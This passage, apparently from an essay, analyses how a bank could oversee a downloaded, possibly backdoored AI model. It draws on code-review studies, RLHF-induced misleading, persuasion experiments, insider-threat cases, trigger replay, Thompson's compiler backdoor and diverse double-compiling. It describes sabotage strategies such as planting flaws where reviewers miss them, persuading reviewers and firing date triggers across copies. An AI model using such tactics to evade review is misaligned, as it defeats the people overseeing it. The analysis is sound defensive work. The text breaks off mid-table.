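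In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect, rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

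The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold over that period, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
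| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes in total, but the number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes at the start, 39 got a written comment from a human reviewer and 11 got no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100. About 65 of them got a comment and 99 got no human review, about nine times as many as at the start. In both periods, a human approved about half of the changes without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the typical reviewer's silent approvals doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

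There is also some evidence that reviewers took AI-written code seriously. After adjusting for size, changes the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance. Reviewers on public projects may be less careful. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did take place.

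The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise at He and colleagues' company. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary quality did not collapse, but the researchers caution that many defects and incidents never lead to a revert. Reverts are an even worse measure of sabotage, because developers undo a change when they notice that it has broken something. A well-hidden flaw leaves the feature working until an attacker uses it, which may be years later. If a model planted such a flaw in one change in 1,000 and nobody noticed, the revert rate would not change. Even if developers found and reverted every one, the rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

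A bank that can't hire more reviewers could review fewer changes in more depth. Suppose it has 2,000 changes a month and 500 hours of reviewers' time, which allows 15 minutes per change. If 200 of the changes affect logins, payments or customer records, the bank could spend two hours on each of those. It could use the remaining 100 hours to spend 20 minutes on each of 300 changes chosen at random from the other 1,800.

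A single flaw among those 1,800 changes would then have only a one-in-six chance of reaching a reviewer. If the model planted ten, and reviewers noticed half of the flaws they read, the bank would have a 58 per cent chance of catching at least one. The attacker would get less from these flaws, provided the bank has correctly identified what the code can affect. The bank's staff or ordinary software should determine this, since a compromised model could describe a dangerous change as routine. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

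### Whether the reviewer notices the flaw

Even reviewers with enough time often miss flaws in plain view. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords to a log file whenever a certain error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method that security experts abandoned long ago. Some participants got no special instructions, and the rest were asked to look for security problems, some with a checklist.

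An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), gave 146 participants about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 participants, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, a well-known mistake that lets an attacker enter database commands through a form. The other 66 received code with a less well-known flaw that has the same root cause, in which the program fails to check that a quantity makes sense. The instructions for this first review did not warn participants about security.

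| Planted flaw | Instructions | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords written to a log | None about security | 3% |
| Passwords written to a log | Look for security problems | 46% |
| Outdated password scrambling | None about security | 21% |
| Outdated password scrambling | Look for security problems | 61% |
| SQL injection | None about security | 65% |
| Unchecked quantity | None about security | 21% |

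Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a very large difference and costs nothing, so any bank that uses a suspect model should do it. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the code. Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged passwords, but the researchers did not assign the review times, so more diligent reviewers may simply have taken longer.

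Most reviewers who had missed a flaw still missed it after a more specific warning. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told the 80 participants who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. As a result, 45 of the 66 participants whose code had the unchecked quantity never found it, even though they knew that the 145 lines contained a vulnerability.

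These participants were volunteers whose only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, and a bank's security specialists would probably do better. Two security engineers who tried out the 2022 task found both flaws. But the researchers chose well-known types of flaw that they could reasonably expect a reviewer to find, and a saboteur would have no reason to do the same.

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, came closer to the bank's situation by giving developers a compromised assistant. Thirty professional developers, 12 of them security experts, each did three programming tasks with one of two kinds of assistant or with none. Those whose assistant wrote code from a description accepted its poisoned code in 70 to 90 per cent of instances. A tool that only completed lines as they typed did less damage, but its users still produced vulnerable code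 in 30 to 80 per cent of tasks. With 30 people divided among three groups, the percentages are rough. The developers were also using the code to finish their own work, and a separate reviewer might have been more critical.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. One person in the team's earlier interviews described hardly looking at what the agent was doing as long as the result worked. Checking only whether the result works is a sensible way to handle accidental mistakes, many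 of which break something, but it is a poor defence against sabotage, because whoever trained the model would want the work to look fine.

### Measuring reviewers with planted flaws

A bank can measure how good its reviewers are by slipping known flaws into some of the work they review and counting how many they catch. Staff need a sealed list of these flaws so that they can remove every one before release. The bank should also count how often reviewers reject sound work, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every flaw.

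If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted flaws, their estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points either way. The bank can use this rate to estimate how many real flaws the reviewers missed. If they found 12 over the same period, there were probably about 20, so about eight got through. This assumes that the real flaws were as easy to find as the planted ones.

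Sabotage could easily violate that assumption, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that shows by how much. For a task x, let b(x) be the chance that the model's work contains a flaw, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets through is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E means the average. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if flaws are more common in the tasks where reviewers are more likely to miss them.

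Suppose a bank's reviewers miss 10 per cent of flaws in easy tasks and 70 per cent in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average miss rate is 40 per cent. If the model puts flaws in a tenth of all tasks at random, 4 per cent of tasks end up with an undetected flaw. If it puts the same number of flaws only in hard tasks, 7 per cent do. The extra 3 points are the covariance between the chance that a task has a flaw and the chance that reviewers would miss it. A test with flaws planted at random would still give a miss rate of 40 per cent, although the reviewers were missing 70 per cent of the model's flaws.

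Ghanem suggests measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own flaws by their miss rate on flaws from an independent source. The ratio would be 1.75 in the example, and 1 if the two were unrelated. The bank can calculate it for ordinary mistakes by having experts exhaustively examine a sample of the model's work, but not for sabotage that the experts also miss. Planted flaws should therefore include some that the bank's best security people designed to be hard to catch, and the bank should treat the resulting catch rate as an optimistic estimate. The same covariance makes a second reviewer less useful than multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates would suggest, which weakens any rule that two people must approve a change.

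Planted flaws may also improve the reviews, because a reviewer who knows that some of this month's work contains deliberate flaws has a reason to keep looking. People's attention tends to lapse when a machine is nearly always right. In experiments that Ghanem summarises, this happened to both experts and novices, and training didn't prevent it. People became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied.

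### Whether the reviewer judges independently

A reviewer may look at a flaw and accept it because the model's account makes it seem reasonable. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research showing that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that it was secure.

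In these cases people relied too much on models that nobody had trained to mislead them. Training can also make a model more misleading without its developers intending it. Developers commonly train models with human feedback, which rewards outputs that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this effect on a small programming model. The training rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, which stood in for the quick checks human evaluators tended to run. Ten students with programming experience then had up to ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

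The training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. The students approved 29.6 per cent of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9 per cent afterwards. In a separate test on questions about long texts, with a three-minute limit, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result for programs. But their tests were usually few and simple, and wrong programs often passed them while failing the benchmark's full set of about 34 tests per problem.

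The models were old and had only seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a specialist with an afternoon to spare would do. But someone who compromises a model could deliberately make it mislead reviewers, which happened here by accident. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe of the model's intermediate calculations that had worked almost perfectly on sleeper agents, and it did little better than chance on their model. When they rewarded real correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. Honest developers can do the same, but a bank that downloads finished weights can't check which reward the developer used.

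### What the persuasion experiments add

Models may also be able to change a reviewer's mind in conversation. The best evidence on persuasion concerns politics and charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and humans argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters raised people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another of the paper's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

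The advantage seems to have come largely from the amount of information the models produced. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A bank could similarly limit the model's explanations to a few sentences and not let it argue with reviewers. Nobody has tested this in technical review, and a model that is only as persuasive as a champion debater could still be a problem.

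Covert persuasion has worked much less well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. For some of them, the assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was detectable but tiny, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

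One reason is that 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This can't fully explain the result, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would average less than 0.06 standard deviations among them. Those people also averaged only about three to five conversations that mentioned basic income in two months, usually in passing.

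A reviewer's situation is different because the model writes about the work under review every time, so a smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer comparison. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A slanted account seems to change attitudes more when people have to read it.

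A reviewer can check a technical claim by running the code or looking up a figure in the bank's records, but nobody can run a test to find out whether universal basic income is a good idea. A specialist who has been told that the model may be hostile should also be harder to persuade than a volunteer chatting about policy. Persuasion is therefore probably a small danger when the reviewer can check the disputed point in a few minutes, and a larger one for questions of judgment, such as how much a borrower's weak cash flow should count against a loan. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but their experiments did not include any auditors.

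### Reviewing without the model's explanation

A deployer can show reviewers the original request, the finished work and the tooling's log of actions, but withhold the model's explanation. Anthropic's automatic checker for its programming agent has a similar restriction. Ghanem recommends that human reviewers form a judgment before they see the machine's verdict, and cites an experiment in which such designs reduced over-reliance.

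Some reviews would be much harder if the reviewer never saw the explanation. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies felt lost when a display separated the result from the steps that produced it. But of the three summaries the researchers compared, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to record a verdict before reading the explanation. If the explanation then changes a rejection into an approval, the reviewer should have to name the fact that changed the verdict and confirm it in the work itself.

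This arrangement works better for code than for advice. Code comments are part of the model's account, but software can remove them before the review. A lending recommendation is almost entirely explanation, so removing the explanation would leave the reviewer little to look at. A loan officer could instead decide the case from the bank's own records before opening the model's recommendation, but would then be doing most of the work the bank had hoped to save.

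## What insider-threat research adds

A compromised model is much like an insider, someone who uses legitimate access against the organisation that granted it. A dishonest loan officer, for example, works on the bank's computers, through accounts the bank created, with permissions it can withdraw at any time. Banks recognise that staff can still do harm under these controls, but the strong claim is that malicious weights cannot do harm under much the same ones.

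Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models working on American government networks pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, because both have authorised access and both can misuse it. Most official rules on insiders refer to "a person", so existing security programmes may not cover models. The memorandum concerns models whose goals differ from what their developers or deployers intended, but a model that someone has compromised would have the same access and could do the same damage. They recommend adapting the measures employers already use on people. Whether those measures would work on a model depends on how human insiders get caught and how closely a model resembles them.

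### How insiders get caught

The CERT insider-threat programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases since 2001, when it began working with the US Secret Service. By 2021 it had more than 3,000, all ending in a criminal conviction or a finding of liability, according to Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021). The main types of harm are fraud, theft of intellectual property, sabotage, espionage and accidents. Insiders who took data out most often used email (141 incidents), followed by removable media (90) and paper (80). The most common form of sabotage was altering critical data (135 incidents, compared with 42 for inserting malicious code). Employers have to let some of their staff do many of these things.

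*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 insider frauds, most at banks and other financial firms. On average, the employee had worked there for more than five years before the fraud began, and the employer then took almost 32 months to detect it. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) updated the average detection time to 42 months.

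Among the cases where Cummings and colleagues knew how the fraud was discovered, audits uncovered 41 per cent. Other non-technical means, such as customers' complaints and co-workers' suspicions, uncovered 39 per cent, and fraud-monitoring software only 6 per cent. The low share for software seems to count against premise 3, that automatic checks can recognise harm, but the researchers note that software may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage, and those would never have become cases. Frauds that nobody discovered are missing too, so the true delays are probably longer.

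*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), an earlier report from the same programme, reviewed 49 incidents of sabotage between 1996 and 2002. Most victims noticed only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working. A planted flaw that leaves everything running normally would give no such warning.

One of these incidents closely resembles a backdoor. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer moved the software that ran its production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. He also planted a logic bomb, code that lies dormant until some condition is met. After the company fired him, the bomb went off and deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

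### Hanssen and the North Korean workers

Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst, passed secrets to Moscow for decades before his conviction in 2001 on fifteen counts of espionage. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, use his case to show how much an insider can learn about an employer's defences. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, so he could react to its investigations. He searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether he was a suspect, changed how he met his Russian contacts when he felt in danger, and avoided transfers that would have required a lie-detector test.

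A more recent case shows that an employer may not know who is using its equipment. *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (Justice Department, April 2026) describes how North Koreans used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The companies sent out work laptops as they would to any new employee. Accomplices kept hundreds of these laptops in their US homes, connected to devices that let the workers operate them from abroad. In early 2024, someone overseas used one of the laptops to reach export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor.

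The scheme has continued. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that federal agents seized 187 laptops and other devices in September raids on more than 40 homes in Texas. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. According to the FBI, the workers now pay Americans to appear on camera in interviews or to give fingerprints, and increasingly pass the work itself to freelancers in other countries.

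These employers owned the laptops and created the accounts, but they were wrong about who was using them. The bank has a similar problem if it downloads weights that several strangers have modified and renamed. Most of the workers were earning money for the North Korean government, so many presumably did the job well enough to keep it. Good work was therefore poor evidence of loyalty, just as good performance on ordinary tasks is poor evidence that a model has no dormant backdoor.

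### Dividing up access

Employers have three long-established ways to limit what one disloyal person can do. Separation of duties splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. The two-person rule requires two people to act together, as when a vault opens only with two managers' keys. Need-to-know limits each person to the information their work requires, however senior or trusted they are.

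The best evidence for separation of duties in Cummings and colleagues' study is how long frauds lasted in different jobs.

| Insider's position | Number of insiders | Average length of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 41 months |
| Management | 31 | 33 months |
| Technical | 4 | 26 months |
| Analysis | 3 | 20 months |
| Customer service | 14 | 10 months |

The researchers attribute this to accountants often being the only check on their own accounting. Some of these groups are very small, and the jobs differ in other ways, so the table supports the rule but is weak evidence of how well it works.

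Miller's cases show that an insider can also talk colleagues out of checking. A currency trader persuaded co-workers not to validate the trades, and a court later ordered the trader to pay $700 million in restitution. In another case, a manager convinced superiors not to adopt a computer system with better controls, then stole nearly $50 million over almost 20 years with the unwitting help of at least nine people.

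The case for the two-person rule is that most insiders act alone. Only 13 of Cummings and colleagues' 67 insiders were known to have had an accomplice, and in nine of those cases all the accomplices were outsiders. Miller later put the figure for fraud at 31 per cent, again mostly involving outsiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies between insiders made up about a tenth of the crimes. But these figures may overstate the protection the rule gives, because an employee who can commit a fraud alone has no reason to recruit anyone.

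The rule can also fail when the same pressure works on both people. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault took two managers to open. The thieves held both managers' families hostage and forced the two to help. A bank that has two copies of one model approve each other's payments has the same weakness, because a single trigger can affect both.

Need-to-know rules help because people can't leak what they have never seen. If the database had shown Hanssen only his own cases, he could not have used it to check whether he was under investigation. Cummings and colleagues recommend strict limits on access to customers' details, and mention a financial institution that forbids its helpdesk staff to print anything or bring pencil and paper to their desks. They base the recommendation on individual cases rather than on a comparison of firms that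 limit access with firms that don't.

Restricting information can also hide warning signs. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, investigators had intercepted his emails to a known terrorist. Bunn and Sagan recount that two offices of the same task force each wrongly believed the other was monitoring his later messages. The only review of Hasan relied on his performance reports, which were all positive, and nobody looked at his more detailed local file. A bank could make the same mistake if its payments, software and customer-service teams each recorded their own AI assistant's odd errors and nobody compared the records.

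### Rules that staff stop following

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, and its ten lessons come from failures at such sites and in banks, armies and intelligence agencies. They chose cases in which something went wrong, so the guide can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. It is more useful for understanding how controls that look sound on paper stop working.

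In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had tired of checking them. A bank whose monitor raises thousands of false alarms should expect its staff to tire of checking them too.

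Years earlier, the company that guarded Y-12 had cheated on its security exercises. Its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, and the company earned top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. If the bank tests its reviewers with planted flaws, the reviewers should not know which work contains them, and the people who run the test should not be paid according to its results.

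In one database, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. An AI model used as a monitor could be compromised too, so a bank that uses one model to monitor another has to ask where both came from.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model has no criminal record, debts or former employers for the bank to check. The nearest substitutes are a record of who trained and altered the weights, and tests before deployment. Losing background checks matters less than it seems, because they do not work very well on people either. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests, and that many insiders turned to crime only after years in the job. Downloaded weights do not change, so a model cannot become malicious after years of use, as those insiders did. Any backdoor is there on the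 first day, but each new version needs fresh tests.

A model also lacks most of the personal warning signs of a human insider. In one study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion, and 97 per cent of the insiders had already worried supervisors or colleagues. The thief Miller describes, who stole $50 million, owned several homes and luxury cars. A model shows no resentment over a bonus and buys nothing, so the bank can learn about it only from its work, its logs and its weights. Audits and customers' complaints carry over to a model fairly well because they concern the work.

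The threat of punishment can deter an employee but not a model. The Justice Department's review of Hanssen listed his belief that he could "get away with it" among the reasons he became a spy. A 20 per cent chance of prison for every theft will put many employees off trying. The same chance of detection does not discourage a model, so it stops only one attempt in five. Whoever trained the model could in principle go to prison, but may be in a country that will not extradite them. Eight people indicted in the North Korean case in June 2025 were still at large when the two Americans were sentenced.

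The bank has an advantage over the FBI, because a model with fixed weights and no notes from earlier sessions cannot learn the bank's defences as Hanssen learned the FBI's. The bank can also change its checks after downloading the model, and the attacker cannot retrain the model in response. The bank loses some of this advantage if the model can read the monitoring software's code or settings while it works.

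The largest difference between a human insider and a compromised model is that the model runs as many copies. A bank with 200 tellers might have one thief among them, but 200 sessions of one assistant all run on the same weights, so a backdoor triggered by a date could activate in all of them on the same morning. If the bank finds the backdoor in one session, though, it has found it in all of them and can shut them all down at once.

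### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In control evaluations, where a model plays the saboteur inside a monitored deployment, oversight stops many attempts but not all. A saboteur that keeps trying should therefore get caught eventually. Even reviewers with only a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten, if the attempts are independent.

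But this assumes that whoever catches the flaw realises it is deliberate. Honest models make so many mistakes that a reviewer who finds a missing security check will usually correct it and move on. If reviewers recognise only one in ten of the flaws they catch as deliberate, the chance of exposure at each attempt falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and the chance over ten attempts falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent.

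| | Every catch recognised as hostile | One catch in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure within 10 attempts | 89% | 18% |
| Chance of exposure within 50 attempts | over 99.9% | 64% |
| Average number of successful attempts before exposure | 4 | 40 |

People also make this mistake with human insiders. Cummings and colleagues describe a temporary bank employee who stole 12 deposit bags containing more than $92,000 over three months. All 12 customers complained that their money had not reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint.

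The bank can do better by keeping one central record of every flaw its reviewers catch and investigating whenever a similar one turns up. In the example, the chance of catching at least two of the ten attempts is 62 per cent, much better than 18 per cent, provided that the flaws are alike enough for someone to connect them. But uncompromised models also repeat their mistakes, so many of these investigations will find no sabotage.

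The 89 per cent figure also depends on the attempts being independent, but copies of one model may all plant the same flaw. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw is a kind reviewers always notice, and an 80 per cent chance that it is a kind they never notice. The chance of exposure is then 20 per cent, whether there is one attempt or ten. A human thief usually spreads thefts over months, so detecting one theft can prevent the rest, but ten copies of a model could make all ten attempts within a minute.

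### Pausing and replaying a model

Some frauds last only as long as the insider is there to hide them. Miller describes a manager at a small bank who stole for five years, covering each theft with money from another account and sending customers false statements. The manager then fell ill, went into hospital and could no longer hide the thefts. A customer raised a concern, and an audit uncovered the scheme. A bank can deliberately create the same situation by pausing a model for a week and giving its work to other staff or a different model. This might expose a model that had been altering its own records, but it would not reveal a flaw in code the model had already delivered.

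The bank can also replay what the model did, which it can't do with an employee. If the tooling has saved the full input, including the date, the documents and the result of each tool call, an investigator can run the model on it again on an isolated machine. The investigator can then change one detail, such as which customer is involved, and compare the outputs.

A model's output is partly random, so each version needs several runs. Suppose the model inserts the flaw in nine of ten runs with the original date and in none of ten runs with another date. If the date made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 8,000 tests. That result would be reason enough to stop using the model, even without proof that anyone had planted the behaviour.

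Replaying an incident is much easier than searching for a backdoor before deployment, because the recorded input already contains the trigger. If one sentence among 1,000 set off the backdoor, the investigator can find it in about ten rounds by testing half of the remaining text each time. Halving can fail if the trigger needs two phrases that end up in different halves. The investigator would then have to remove one sentence at a time, which takes about 1,000 rounds, but software can run these unsupervised. Replay works badly if the backdoor goes off only once in every few hundred appearances of its trigger, because the investigator could run the original input dozens of times without setting it off again.

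## Narrower tasks and independent second copies of the work

Monitors, reviewers and investigators catch only some attempts at harm. A bank that wants the strong claim to be nearly true can instead give the model a job so narrow that little can go wrong, or have a second system do the same job and compare the results.

### A model that can only answer

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an extreme form of restriction, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They had in mind a future system more intelligent than people, with goals that might be flawed. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even without tools, it can affect the world through people who act on its answers.

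How dangerous an oracle AI is depends on the kinds of answers it can give. One that writes essays can mislead its readers, and one that writes software can plant flaws in the code. Limiting the oracle to yes or no prevents both, but most questions worth asking don't have a yes-or-no answer. The same trade-off between safety and usefulness applies to a compromised model with ordinary abilities.

Suppose the bank uses a downloaded model only to sort incoming letters into four queues: fraud, lost cards, complaints and everything else. The tooling picks the label with the highest model score and ignores anything else the model produces. Because the model can't write code or argue with a reviewer, it can only put letters in the wrong queue.

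The bank can also limit what the model sees. The sorting model needs only the letter, so it never reads an access key or another customer's balance. Its label could leak two bits to an outsider who notices which department replies, but the only secrets it has read are in the letter, and the sender already knows them. The model may also know other customers' secrets if the bank trained it on their letters, since models can memorise parts of their training data.

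Hiding who the work is for removes many likely triggers. The tooling can replace names, account numbers and dates with placeholders before the model reads the letter, and it can strip the owner's name from source code before a programming assistant sees it. But the rest of the text may still identify the customer, and an attacker who can write to the bank can put a trigger phrase in the letter.

Restricting the input to a short list of possibilities would solve this. Suppose a lending model sees only five facts about each applicant, such as income and existing debt, and the tooling puts each fact into one of eight bands. That makes 8⁵, or 32,768, possible applications. At one a second, the bank could run the model on all of them in about nine hours, save the answers in a table and switch the model off. The table would cover every input the tooling accepts, so no trigger could remain untested.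 Analysts could also search the table for cases where a strong applicant is refused and a weaker one is approved.

At that point, though, the bank hardly needs a language model, since an ordinary scoring formula could fill in the same table. Language models are useful largely because they can handle requests that nobody listed in advance.

Restricting the output has a similar drawback. As an invented example, suppose sixteen fixed replies can deal with 60 per cent of the bank's 10,000 daily enquiries, and employees spend five minutes on each of the rest. That is 333 hours of work a day, or about 44 full-time staff. A bank facing that workload might prefer an assistant that writes freely.

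### Thompson's compiler

Having work done twice is an old defence against untrustworthy software, and the best-known example concerns compilers. A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described how he had compromised a compiler.

Thompson changed a C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program. When it compiled that program, it added a password that let Thompson log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change. But the compiler was itself written in C, and programmers compiled each new version with the old one. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes when compiling it. He compiled this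 version once, installed it and deleted the changes from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. A bank that downloads a model's weights is even worse off, because weights have no readable version to check.

### Wheeler's answer

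Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed an idea of Henry Spencer's into a way to detect such a compiler. In the simplest case, the defender has a suspect compiler A, its published source code s, and an unrelated compiler T that can also compile s.

1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. The result is another compiler, C.
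3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will usually contain different machine instructions from A, because different compilers translate the same source code differently. But if A has not been tampered with, A and B both behave exactly as s specifies, so they compile the same source code into the same executable. The publisher made A by compiling s with an untampered compiler built from s, and the defender made C the same way, so A and C should match. If A contains Thompson's changes, C will not match it, because those changes are in neither s nor T and so will be missing from C.

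Wheeler formally proves that a match means the source code accurately describes the compiler. The source code could still contain something malicious, but people can now find it by reading the code. The proof assumes that the compiler built from s is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

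The compiler T can be slow, lack features, or even be malicious, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this particular job. To escape detection, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* shows why the choice matters, using the GNU Mes compiler as an example. Its developers rebuilt it on three operating systems and got identical results. Because all three builds used versions of GCC, Wheeler thinks the match adds only limited confidence, though the developers later got the same result with a different compiler.

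On the same page, Wheeler recounts that Thompson actually put his compromised compiler into use. A bug made it grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. People noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, perhaps without realising what they had found.

Wheeler's method would be hard to apply to weights. The equivalent of source code would be the training data and the training program, which developers seldom publish in full, and repeating a large model's training would be extremely expensive. Even an exact match would show only that this data had produced these weights. The bank would still have to search an enormous amount of text for perhaps 250 poisoned documents. Having two models do the same job and comparing their work is more practical.

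### When two honest answers differ

A bit-for-bit comparison works for compilers because the source code and the compiler together determine a single correct output. If the bank asks two uncompromised models for a password-reset page, it will get two different programs, and the comparison will raise a false alarm every time.

The bank can instead compare what the programs do. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version on each input and follows the majority. If one version has a flaw that testing missed, the others outvote it when it gives a wrong output. This works only where the specification determines the right output. Two secure password-reset pages generate different random links, so comparing the links would not show that a third program's links are easy to guess.

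The method also relies on the versions seldom failing together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

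About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests.

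| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
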